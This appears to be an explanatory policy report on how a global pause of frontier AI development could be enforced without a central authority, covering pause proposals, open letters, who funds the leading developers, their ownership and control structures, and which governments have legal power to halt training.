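# Enforcing a global AI pause without a central authority

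## What would it take to enforce a global AI pause?

An AI pause is a halt to the development of AI systems above a given level of capability or computing power, either for a fixed period or until some condition is met. The proposals concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Companies in several countries do that work, with money from private investors, governments and state-controlled funds. If one country halts its own developers, developers elsewhere can carry on, so most advocates want a pause that covers everyone at the frontier. No central authority exists that can order every state and company to pause and compel them to obey.

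Advocates of a pause fear, among other things, that developers will lose control of AI systems they do not fully understand, and that criminals or hostile states will use them to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Opponents answer that a pause would delay medical and economic benefits and might let whoever ignored it take the lead.

### What each proposal would stop

A company makes a frontier model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips in a data centre spend weeks or months adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it performs well. Before the run, staff test new methods in smaller experiments, and afterwards the company releases the model to users. A pause could cover research, training, deployment or the construction of data centres.

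Proposals for a pause usually target training runs, because engineers can count how much computation each run takes. A rule could forbid any run above a stated number of FLOP, the single arithmetic operations a computer performs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, made the case for such a limit in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It argued that most researchers accept total computation as a good proxy for how powerful a system will be. But as methods improve, developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so unless the limit is lowered, it will allow more capable systems each year.

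An AI pause can be fixed-term, ending on a set date, or conditional, starting or ending with an event. Under a conditional pause, developers stop when tests show an agreed danger sign, or stay stopped until safeguards catch up. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* treats the conditional pause as the serious version of the idea because few credible people want to freeze all AI forever. This kind of pause would cover only the most capable systems and would need verification (a way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement) among the handful of developers able to build them.

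Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it. The word spread in 2026 through proposals from AI companies and their staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Pacing has been modest in practice so far. On 30 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control*, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors.

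Campaigners for an AI ban usually want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Most of them would lift the ban under certain conditions, so "ban" in this debate often means a very long conditional pause.

| Proposal | Training runs | Other AI research | Deployment | Data-centre construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
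| Fixed-term pause, as proposed in 2023 | Runs above the limit stop | Continues | Existing systems stay on the market | Continues |
| Conditional pause | Runs above the limit stop while the condition holds | Depends on the agreement | May wait for safeguards | Depends on the agreement |
| Pacing | Continue, with delays and outside checks | Continues, with possible waiting periods | Continues after checks | Continues |
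| Ban on superintelligence | Runs meant to produce it stop | Work aimed at it stops | Other AI tools stay available | Unspecified |

These differences affect enforcement. An inspector could in principle compare a compute limit with the chips and electricity that a data centre uses. Whether a ban on superintelligence covers a system depends on what that system will be able to do once it exists, and critics object that nobody has drawn a precise line between very capable AI and superintelligence. Pacing is hard to verify because, from the outside, a company that is holding back looks much like a company whose next model is late. This is one reason Amodei's plan begins with evaluators working inside the companies.

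### Five functions of enforcement

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. Three days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, grounded the model and kept the order in force for twenty months. No US airline defied the order, because the US government could perform five functions at once.

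The FAA could set the rule because Congress had given it power to prohibit unsafe flying, and its order named the models. It had jurisdiction, or legal power over the airlines, since every US airline flies under an FAA certificate and every foreign airline needs permission to enter US airspace. It could detect a breach because an airliner in flight shows up on radar. It could judge a breach, with investigators to establish the facts and courts to hear the airline's side. And it could impose a penalty, from a fine up to the loss of the certificate an airline needs to operate. An order is much weaker if any of these is missing. For example, a heavy fine does little if nobody can see the flight, and a regulator that cannot reach the aircraft's owner gains little from perfect radar.

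Amodei proposed something similar for AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the US government would be able to block or reverse a model's release. Such a law could supply all five functions inside the United States. But it would apply to deployment, and a pause would have to apply earlier, to training runs that the public never sees.

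The grounding of the 737 MAX became worldwide although no world body ordered it. China's regulator acted two days before the FAA and the European Union's acted one day before, each for its own airspace, and other regulators did the same. So parallel national orders can add up to a global halt. But a developer that keeps training while its rivals stop might gain a great deal and might hope to do it unseen, whereas an airline that kept flying the 737 MAX would have gained little, frightened its passengers, and could hardly have hidden the flights.

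### No government above governments

The FAA could act as it did because it belongs to a sovereign state, which has supreme legal authority within its territory and no legal superior outside it. The United Nations Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members, and states take on most international duties by consent, usually by joining treaties they can also leave. The UN Security Council comes closest to an exception because its decisions can bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them.

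International relations scholars call the absence of a central authority anarchy, by which they do not mean disorder. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist most associated with the idea, argued in the 1970s that states with no authority to protect them must look after their own security, and so watch closely what rivals stand to gain from any agreement. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull responded to more pessimistic views of anarchy by arguing that states without a common government still form a kind of society, with diplomacy, law and rules that they mostly keep. For example, thousands of international flights follow common standards each day, although no world government makes the airlines comply.

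Anarchy therefore does not rule out a global pause. It does change who would have to enforce one.

Governments would have to set the rule together, and a treaty would bind only those that joined. Each government would still have jurisdiction over the companies, people and buildings on its own territory, and could reach foreign ones only indirectly, for instance by refusing to sell them chips. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, but only where the states have accepted its authority. Other governments would have to punish violations through trade restrictions, sanctions or, at the extreme, force. In nearly every case these governments would also be parties to the deal, and some of them would be competitors of the state they were meant to punish.

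Detection would fall to national agencies, intelligence services and any inspectors whom governments agreed to let in. In an Australian Institute of International Affairs article, Muhammad Amir is pessimistic about detection because a warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas AI needs data, algorithms, compute and talent, which are spread across the world economy. He concludes that nuclear arms control is a good template for the rules but a bad one for enforcing them. His argument is strong for algorithms and talent, which leave few physical traces. It is weaker for compute, because the largest training runs need very large data centres, which are hard to hide.

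At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were "not adequately equipped" for the shift. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing the risks. Those talks would start work on the rule and leave the other four functions for later.

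### Who was asked to stop, 2023 to 2026

The modern demand for a pause dates from March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and Elon Musk. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", but the letter did not specify who would verify it or what penalty a company would face for continuing.

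The Future of Life Institute had reasons to think that a request might be enough. In its FAQs, it described the developers concerned as a very small group, and supposed that they would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. It dismissed the worry that other countries would catch up, on the grounds that six months was too short for that, though this answer gets weaker as the pause gets longer. It also cited the precedent of biologists who halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and agreed on rules for resuming them at the Asilomar conference of 1975. The comparison is somewhat generous to the letter, since most of those biologists depended on public grants and their funders could easily penalize them, whereas AI companies had private money and products to sell.

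The companies did not pause. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told MIT Technology Review (2023) that it had made it acceptable to voice such concerns, but that the companies were "still going full steam ahead". By then he was lobbying for a US agency modelled on the drug regulator, and for the government to force a pause. After a year the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, and Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, judged in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up. He did credit governments with a flurry of activity. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act, but none of these measures halted AI development. Aguirre concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside",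 and he now addressed lawmakers.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a shorter and more sweeping demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, signed alongside Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement is addressed to no one and does not specify who should enact the prohibition, who would decide that the scientists agree, or whose public has to approve. These omissions probably made it easier for such a mixed group to sign, but they leave all five functions open.

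National legislators have since tried to fill part of the gap. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of artificial superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another in the US Congress. Either bill would establish a rule and a jurisdiction, but only for one country. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records demand for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI.

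The best-known appeal of 2026 came from inside the industry and asked for less than the request three years earlier that companies halt immediately. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. They were asking it to prepare for something it could not do alone. The blogger thezvi, who reprints and endorses the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the employees wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now.

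### Obstacle or safeguard

Not everyone in the industry wants even that. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* lists the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who would continue at full speed. People who do want to slow AI development interpret the lack of a central authority in two opposite ways.

Many regard the lack of a central authority as the obstacle to a global pause. Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that voluntary limits reward whichever countries or companies ignore them, and that only a global agreement will do. Fauchet leaves open who would measure the limits and monitor compliance. Others regard the lack of a central authority as a safeguard, because a body able to compel every government and company would have nobody outside it to keep it in check. Some critics of the July letter saw "international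 tyranny" even in laying the groundwork for a deal. Both views can be right, since the powers needed to enforce a pause would also make whoever held them dangerous.

The choice may be less stark if a pause can start without a worldwide authority. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's work on strategic futures and signed the July letter, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start, with other countries following their lead. Whether he is right depends a good deal on how many countries' companies and money are needed to develop frontier AI.

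## Who pays for and builds the most capable AI systems?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI systems. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026. China's include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and the e-commerce group Alibaba. France has a smaller developer, Mistral. The money comes from many more countries, and some of it comes from governments whose countries have no frontier developer.

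A funder has power over a pause if the work would stop without its money, or if its investment gives it a say in what the company does. Few funders meet either condition. The largest sums come from a handful of American companies that spend their own earnings and borrowed money. The Gulf states with widely reported investments hold small stakes in companies that others control.

### The largest technology companies

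The biggest spenders are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. In the third quarter of 2026 their capital spending, mostly on chips and data centres, came to $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. They plan to spend another $232 billion by the end of December, which could bring the year's total to $740 billion. LaC News24's Italian report, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, puts Amazon's spending for the year at about $220 billion, Alphabet's at $200 billion, Microsoft's at $175 billion and Meta's at $150 billion. Only part of this money pays for frontier development, since the same data centres also store customers' files and run finished models for the public.

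A company that can fund its own AI training doesn't need investors' permission. Google can train its Gemini models on chips it designed, in data centres it owns, with money from search advertising. But Google, Meta and Amazon now borrow to cover part of their investment. Together they had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025, and a year later they were $45.2 billion short, Finance.ua reports. Along with Microsoft and Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Bank of America thinks capital spending by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027.

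Lenders and shareholders could slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Alphabet lost about an eighth of its market value after it published its third-quarter results. But investors worried about returns would put the most pressure on the financially weakest companies, regardless of how dangerous their models are, and would invest again once profits improved.

### Outside investors and the stock market

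OpenAI and Anthropic have no search engine or online shop to fund them, so they have raised large sums from outside investors. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* lists $50 billion from Amazon, of which $35 billion depends on future conditions, and $30 billion each from the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Those three companies promised nine-tenths of the money. Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI computing power, so some of their investment returns to them as revenue.

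OpenAI collected the first $11 billion of another funding round in November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg (summarised in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026). OpenAI had wanted at least $30 billion, but lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors grew nervous about the cost of data centres.

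Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private placement (a direct sale of shares to chosen buyers), according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). No company had ever raised as much by listing. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), the buyers in the private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing power.

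Much of this money is already committed. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, while the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. During a pause in training, customers would keep the rented machines in use by running existing models, but the pause would threaten the growth Anthropic needs to pay for the machines. Whoever enforced a pause would have to decide what happens to contracts like these, or expect the companies and their suppliers to resist it together.

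### MGX and Abu Dhabi

The most prominent state-backed investor in frontier AI is MGX, from Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), the success of ChatGPT persuaded the emirate in 2023 that it needed an investment vehicle just for AI. Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology established MGX in March 2024, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s board meeting* (2025) from WAM, the state news agency. The founding partners were Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund with about $385 billion, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

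Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX raises Dh180 billion from institutional, elite investors* (2026) describes MGX as a private investment firm, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* describes it as state-owned. Both descriptions have some basis. State bodies founded MGX and a senior official chairs it, so it is a sovereign investor in the ordinary sense. But its first fund, which closed in mid-2026 with commitments of $49 billion, also raised money from foreign pension funds and other large institutions (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). If Abu Dhabi wanted to use MGX to slow AI down, it would be doing so partly with the money of outside investors who expect a return.

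MGX owns shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which compete directly with one another. It has invested in OpenAI repeatedly, including in the March 2026 round. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) says MGX co-led that round, but *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation* (The Paypers) lists it only as a participant. It joined xAI's $20 billion round in January. It already held shares in Anthropic when it co-led a $30 billion round in February, and it bought more in a $65 billion round in May and again at the November listing.

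An MGX spokesperson put the unrealised gain on its Anthropic shares at roughly $20 billion at the close of the first day's trading, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). The shares fell about 8.5 per cent the next day, which would have removed at least $1.7 billion. MGX has not published the size of its holding, but a $20 billion gain implies shares worth at least that much, or about 1.5 per cent of Anthropic, whose market value at that close was $1.3 trillion according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Amazon and Alphabet are the only significant shareholders Anthropic disclosed, so MGX's holding is probably below 5 per cent.

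MGX has also invested in data centres. In January 2025 it became a partner in Stargate, through which OpenAI, SoftBank and the software company Oracle plan to spend as much as $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, an anonymous online dossier, relays a report by The Information that MGX initially committed about $7 billion, which neither MGX nor its partners appear to have confirmed. MGX may have more influence at Aligned Data Centers, one of the largest American operators. Kruppa and Gardizy's *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers* reports that MGX was due to become Aligned's biggest shareholder after a group of investors bought the company for $40 billion. The largest owner of a data-centre company can press it to build less, but cannot easily evict a tenant who has signed a lease.

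In France, MGX is working with Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance on a group of sites that could reach 3 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Mistral will have priority access to the computing power. Two governments are therefore helping to pay for a developer that might otherwise be unable to compete, and either would probably see a pause as locking in the American lead.

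At home, Abu Dhabi supplies land and electricity as well as money. G42 is building a one-gigawatt Stargate campus in the emirate with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and the network-equipment maker Cisco. According to a Gulf News article that promotes the region, this is OpenAI's first large data-centre campus outside the United States. A host government can cut the power to a data centre, which is much faster and less selective than a shareholder's vote. But this only stops machines inside the country, and a developer with spare capacity elsewhere could move the training run. Abu Dhabi also has a good deal to lose, because it needs American permission to import the most advanced chips and wants more of them.

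Abu Dhabi's MGX plans to put up to 80 per cent of its portfolio into American projects, The National reports. Abu Dhabi's investments give the US government at least as much power over Abu Dhabi as they give Abu Dhabi over American AI, because the companies and buildings it has paid for are in the United States.

### Other sovereign investors

In 2025, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, became the first Middle Eastern investor to back Anthropic. It has also invested in xAI. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had at first refused Gulf money on national-security and moral grounds, then changed its mind. The reversal shows that competition for capital can weaken a company's scruples, which matters for how far anyone should trust a voluntary promise to hold back.

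Saudi Arabia invests through Humain, an AI company owned by its Public Investment Fund (PIF). Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, which made it a significant minority shareholder, according to Nairametrics. After xAI merged with SpaceX, Humain held a much smaller share of a much larger company.

Two Singaporean state investors, GIC and Temasek, have funded AI developers. GIC led Anthropic's February funding round with the investment firm Coatue and has put in more than $4.5 billion in total, according to press reports that Asianet Newsable collected. Temasek took part in OpenAI's March round.

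Norway's fund, the largest in the world, instead owns small parts of thousands of listed companies, on average about 1.5 per cent of each. Its rules keep it out of most unlisted companies and limit it to 10 per cent of the votes in any company. So it has shared in the AI boom mainly through companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. It can buy shares in any frontier developer that lists on a stock exchange.

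Sovereign funds still provide a modest share of AI investment. Researchers at IE University in Spain counted $404 billion of direct investments by sovereign funds worldwide in the eighteen months to December 2025, according to a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, *地缘政治重塑投资版图 主权财富基金加码AI并转向国家战略* (2026). About a third was related to AI, or roughly $90 billion a year. Javier Capapé, who edited the study, warned that it covers only disclosed deals, which he calls the tip of the iceberg. But even if the true figure were twice as high, it would equal about a quarter of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026. At that rate, the four companies would invest the equivalent of MGX's $49 billion fund in just over three weeks.

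The comparison understates how much a developer that cannot fund itself depends on sovereign investors. In October 2026, UAE funds discussed putting as much as $10 billion into OpenAI's new funding round, a third of the original target, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). If the funds had all refused, OpenAI would have had to find other investors or scale back, but it could have kept operating because it also has revenue from customers.

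### State money in China and the United States

China's central government has put most of its AI money into hardware, which its companies cannot buy freely abroad. In May 2024 the finance ministry and large state banks set up the third phase of the national chip fund, with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In January 2025 that fund helped launch a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Cities invest too. In March 2025 Zhipu, a developer of large language models, took money from state-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, three cities that hoped to attract AI businesses.

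Even so, private companies do much of the spending. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud computing and AI, more than the capital of either national fund but less than Amazon invested in the third quarter of 2026. DeepSeek's founder paid for its early models with his hedge fund's profits, and in October 2026 the company was close to raising $12 billion from investors, Nairametrics reports. If the Chinese government wanted to stop these companies, withdrawing subsidies would be slow. It would instead use its legal and political authority over them, which does not depend on having funded their work.

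The US government is mainly a customer of its frontier AI developers, and too small a customer for procurement to give it much leverage over them. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so losing such a contract would hardly force it to stop training. Courts also limit how the government can use procurement as pressure. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a page for investors.

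The US government also pays for research that uses frontier AI. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, the Department of Energy is connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI models. The programme gives the government a reason to want better models and the companies another powerful customer.

Direct ownership is newer. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a plan to give the government 5 per cent of his company, if a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East is right. That stake would be worth more than $60 billion at the November valuation, but whether it could help enforce a pause would depend on the rights attached to it.

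### What a stake allows

Most large American companies, including the frontier developers, are incorporated in Delaware or in states with similar laws, where shareholders elect the directors who run the company. A shareholder with 3 per cent can vote, ask to inspect certain records and complain in public, but it cannot order the company to stop a training run. If it sells its shares, another investor owns them and the company keeps the cash it raised by issuing them. Refusing to invest again hurts the company only if nobody else will. Plenty of other investors were willing to buy at Anthropic's listing, where the company increased the number of shares on sale by about 19 per cent and still priced them above the range it had first announced.

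A rich and outspoken investor can still have little influence if its stake is small. In November 2025, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held a little over 1 per cent of Tesla, announced that it would vote against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. Shareholders approved the package with more than three-quarters of the vote.

Large investors in private companies can bargain for more, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. These vetoes usually protect the investor's money, for example by blocking a sale on bad terms, and rarely extend to research. State-backed foreign investors that want a quick and quiet deal have an added reason to take a passive stake, because a US government committee can review foreign investments that bring a board seat or access to sensitive technology.

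| Actor | Instrument | Latest amount | Control it confers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Own revenue and borrowing | Up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026 | Full control of their own training and data centres |
| Amazon and Google, as investors in Anthropic | Non-voting shares | 14.7% and 13.7% of the company | No general vote, but influence as suppliers of computing |
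| Public shareholders in Anthropic | Ordinary shares | $81.3 billion raised in November 2026 | 49.9% of general votes, all holders together |
| MGX | Minority stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Sizes undisclosed; about $20 billion of paper gains on Anthropic | Little, unless it has undisclosed contractual rights |
| Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Singapore | Minority stakes | Humain $3 billion in xAI; GIC reportedly over $4.5 billion in Anthropic | Little, with the same caveat |
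| Chinese state funds | Equity and subsidies | Chip fund of 344 billion yuan; AI fund of 60 billion yuan | Some, on top of the state's legal powers |
| US government | Contracts, research programmes, equity | Up to $200 million per developer (2025); about 10% of Intel | Can cancel contracts; votes its Intel shares with the board on most matters |
| Host governments (UAE, France) | Land, power, permits | One gigawatt under construction; up to 3 planned | Can shut down machines on their own territory |

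Anthropic's share structure separates ownership from control about as far as possible. Amazon and Google together own 28.4 per cent of the company, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* calculates from its filing, all in a class of shares without general voting rights. Ordinary shareholders have one vote per share, but a single special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. The seven co-founders decide by majority how to use that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so any four of them can together outvote all other shareholders on those matters.

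However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, chooses most of the directors, not the founders. The trust can also remove those directors, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public mission alongside profit, so they could defend a decision to delay a model more easily than directors elsewhere. Anthropic has warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that mission.

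A few people could probably pause Anthropic from within, and no government or sovereign fund is among them. Small groups also control other American developers. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, Google's founders control a majority at Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the board of the business. This makes a voluntary pause easier to arrange than the long lists of shareholders suggest, because fewer than a dozen people might be enough to agree on one for several companies. It also means that outsiders cannot buy the power to impose a pause.

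A government can attach stronger rights to a small stake. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company bought 1 per cent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. In 2025 the US government approved Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel after receiving a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants. A golden share in a frontier developer could in principle carry a veto over training runs above a compute limit. But a company would agree to one only under pressure, and the government best placed to apply that pressure already has jurisdiction over the company. Abu Dhabi could ask for such a veto as a condition of its next investment, but OpenAI could take another investor's money, and Washington would be unlikely to let a foreign state decide when American companies may train their models.

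### Could an owner of several rivals favour restraint?

MGX's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it no more control over any of them than it would have if it had invested in that company alone. But they might make it less eager to see one company overtake the others than an investor in only that company would be, because MGX would gain on one holding and lose on the other two.

Suppose an investor owns 2 per cent of each of two rival developers. The first rushes out a model that adds $50 billion to its own value and takes $60 billion off its rival's. The investor gains $1 billion on one stake and loses $1.2 billion on the other, and would rather the first company had waited. An investor with only the first stake would gain $1 billion and approve. More generally, an investor who owns a fraction *a* of the first company and *b* of the second prefers restraint when *b* times the second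 company's loss exceeds *a* times the first company's gain.

Economists call this common ownership and have studied it mostly as a threat to consumers. In a 2018 paper, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that shared shareholders raised ticket prices on American air routes by 3 to 7 per cent, presumably because airlines with the same owners competed less. Later researchers re-examined the airline data and found no such effect, so the evidence that common ownership reduces competition is far from settled. Even the original paper found only slightly higher prices, whereas a pause would require companies to give up their main line of work for a time.

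MGX's other investments also give it reasons to favour a race between developers. It owns data centres, which become more valuable as demand for computing rises. In the example above, if the contest between the two developers added $1 billion to the value of a data-centre company in which the investor held 30 per cent, the investor would gain $300 million there. After the net loss of $200 million, it would still be $100 million better off. MGX's stated purpose is to speed up the development and adoption of AI. In October 2026 its board discussed selling some holdings to return money early to its investors, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026). A pause would probably lower the prices it could get for them.

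Norway's fund may be the best candidate for an owner that would restrain AI developers, because it holds shares in almost every large listed company worldwide. If an AI accident damaged banks, hospitals and power grids, the fund would lose far more on the rest of its portfolio than it could gain on AI shares. It therefore has a stronger financial reason for caution than MGX, but even less ability to act on it.

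Common ownership also does little to connect US and Chinese developers, whose rivalry matters most for a global pause. US rules in force since January 2025 bar American investors from investing in many advanced Chinese AI developers, so few large shareholders have much at stake in both countries. Saudi Arabia is a partial exception. Its state oil company's venture fund reportedly invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu in 2024, and the Saudi company Humain bought into xAI in 2026. Even if MGX persuaded all three developers it has invested in to wait, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies could continue.

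The investors with leverage over several rival AI developers are those that also supply them. Amazon owns 14.7 per cent of Anthropic, has promised OpenAI up to $50 billion, and provides computing power to both. Amazon could slow both companies far more by withholding that computing power than by voting as a shareholder. But it would break its contracts and lose revenue it needs to pay for its own data centres, so it is very unlikely to do this unless a government orders it to.

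## Which governments could order a halt, and where would their orders stop?

China and the UAE could probably stop a training run at home without passing a new law. Neither could stop the American companies that lead the field. The United States has jurisdiction over those companies, but no statute clearly lets it stop them from training.

| Government | Training | Release and market access | Data-centre construction |
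|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No clear power; emergency laws untested | Has cut off foreign access through export controls, on contested grounds | Mostly state and local permits and grid approvals |
| China | No specific law, but the state can order companies to stop | Can refuse or suspend public AI services | Can refuse land and energy approvals |
| European Union | None under the AI Act; privacy regulators can bar the use of certain data | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Left to member states |
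| United Kingdom | Emergency regulations or a new act | No general power; privacy and online-safety regulators can act against some services | Planning and grid approvals |
| United Arab Emirates | Decree, or instructions to state-linked companies | Can block online services | Controls land, power and permits |

### American law since 2023

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the March 2023 open letter, found that no federal or state body had clear legal authority to order one. It predicted that companies would immediately challenge a moratorium in court, even one passed by Congress. They could argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives them a right to train on data they obtained lawfully. Since then, the US government has found a way to cut off access to a finished model, but it still has no clear power over training.

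The law that people most often suggest using to order a halt is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct industry for national defence. In 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering powers to order developers to report on their training runs and safety tests, but President Trump rescinded that order in 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes two ways a president might go further. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or it could order the others to prioritise different work over frontier models. In principle, it could give a data centre so many urgent defence jobs that no capacity remained for a training run.

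The institute thought such uses unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the Act to get masks and ventilators made faster. In October 2026 Trump invoked the Act to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Because the Act is about production, a judge might well doubt that Congress meant it to let the president shut down an industry's output.

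The Defense Production Act also does not let the government seize a data centre. Congress allowed the power to requisition property to lapse in 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during a war. Most of the Act's remaining provisions are temporary. They were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and Congress used a stopgap funding bill to extend them.

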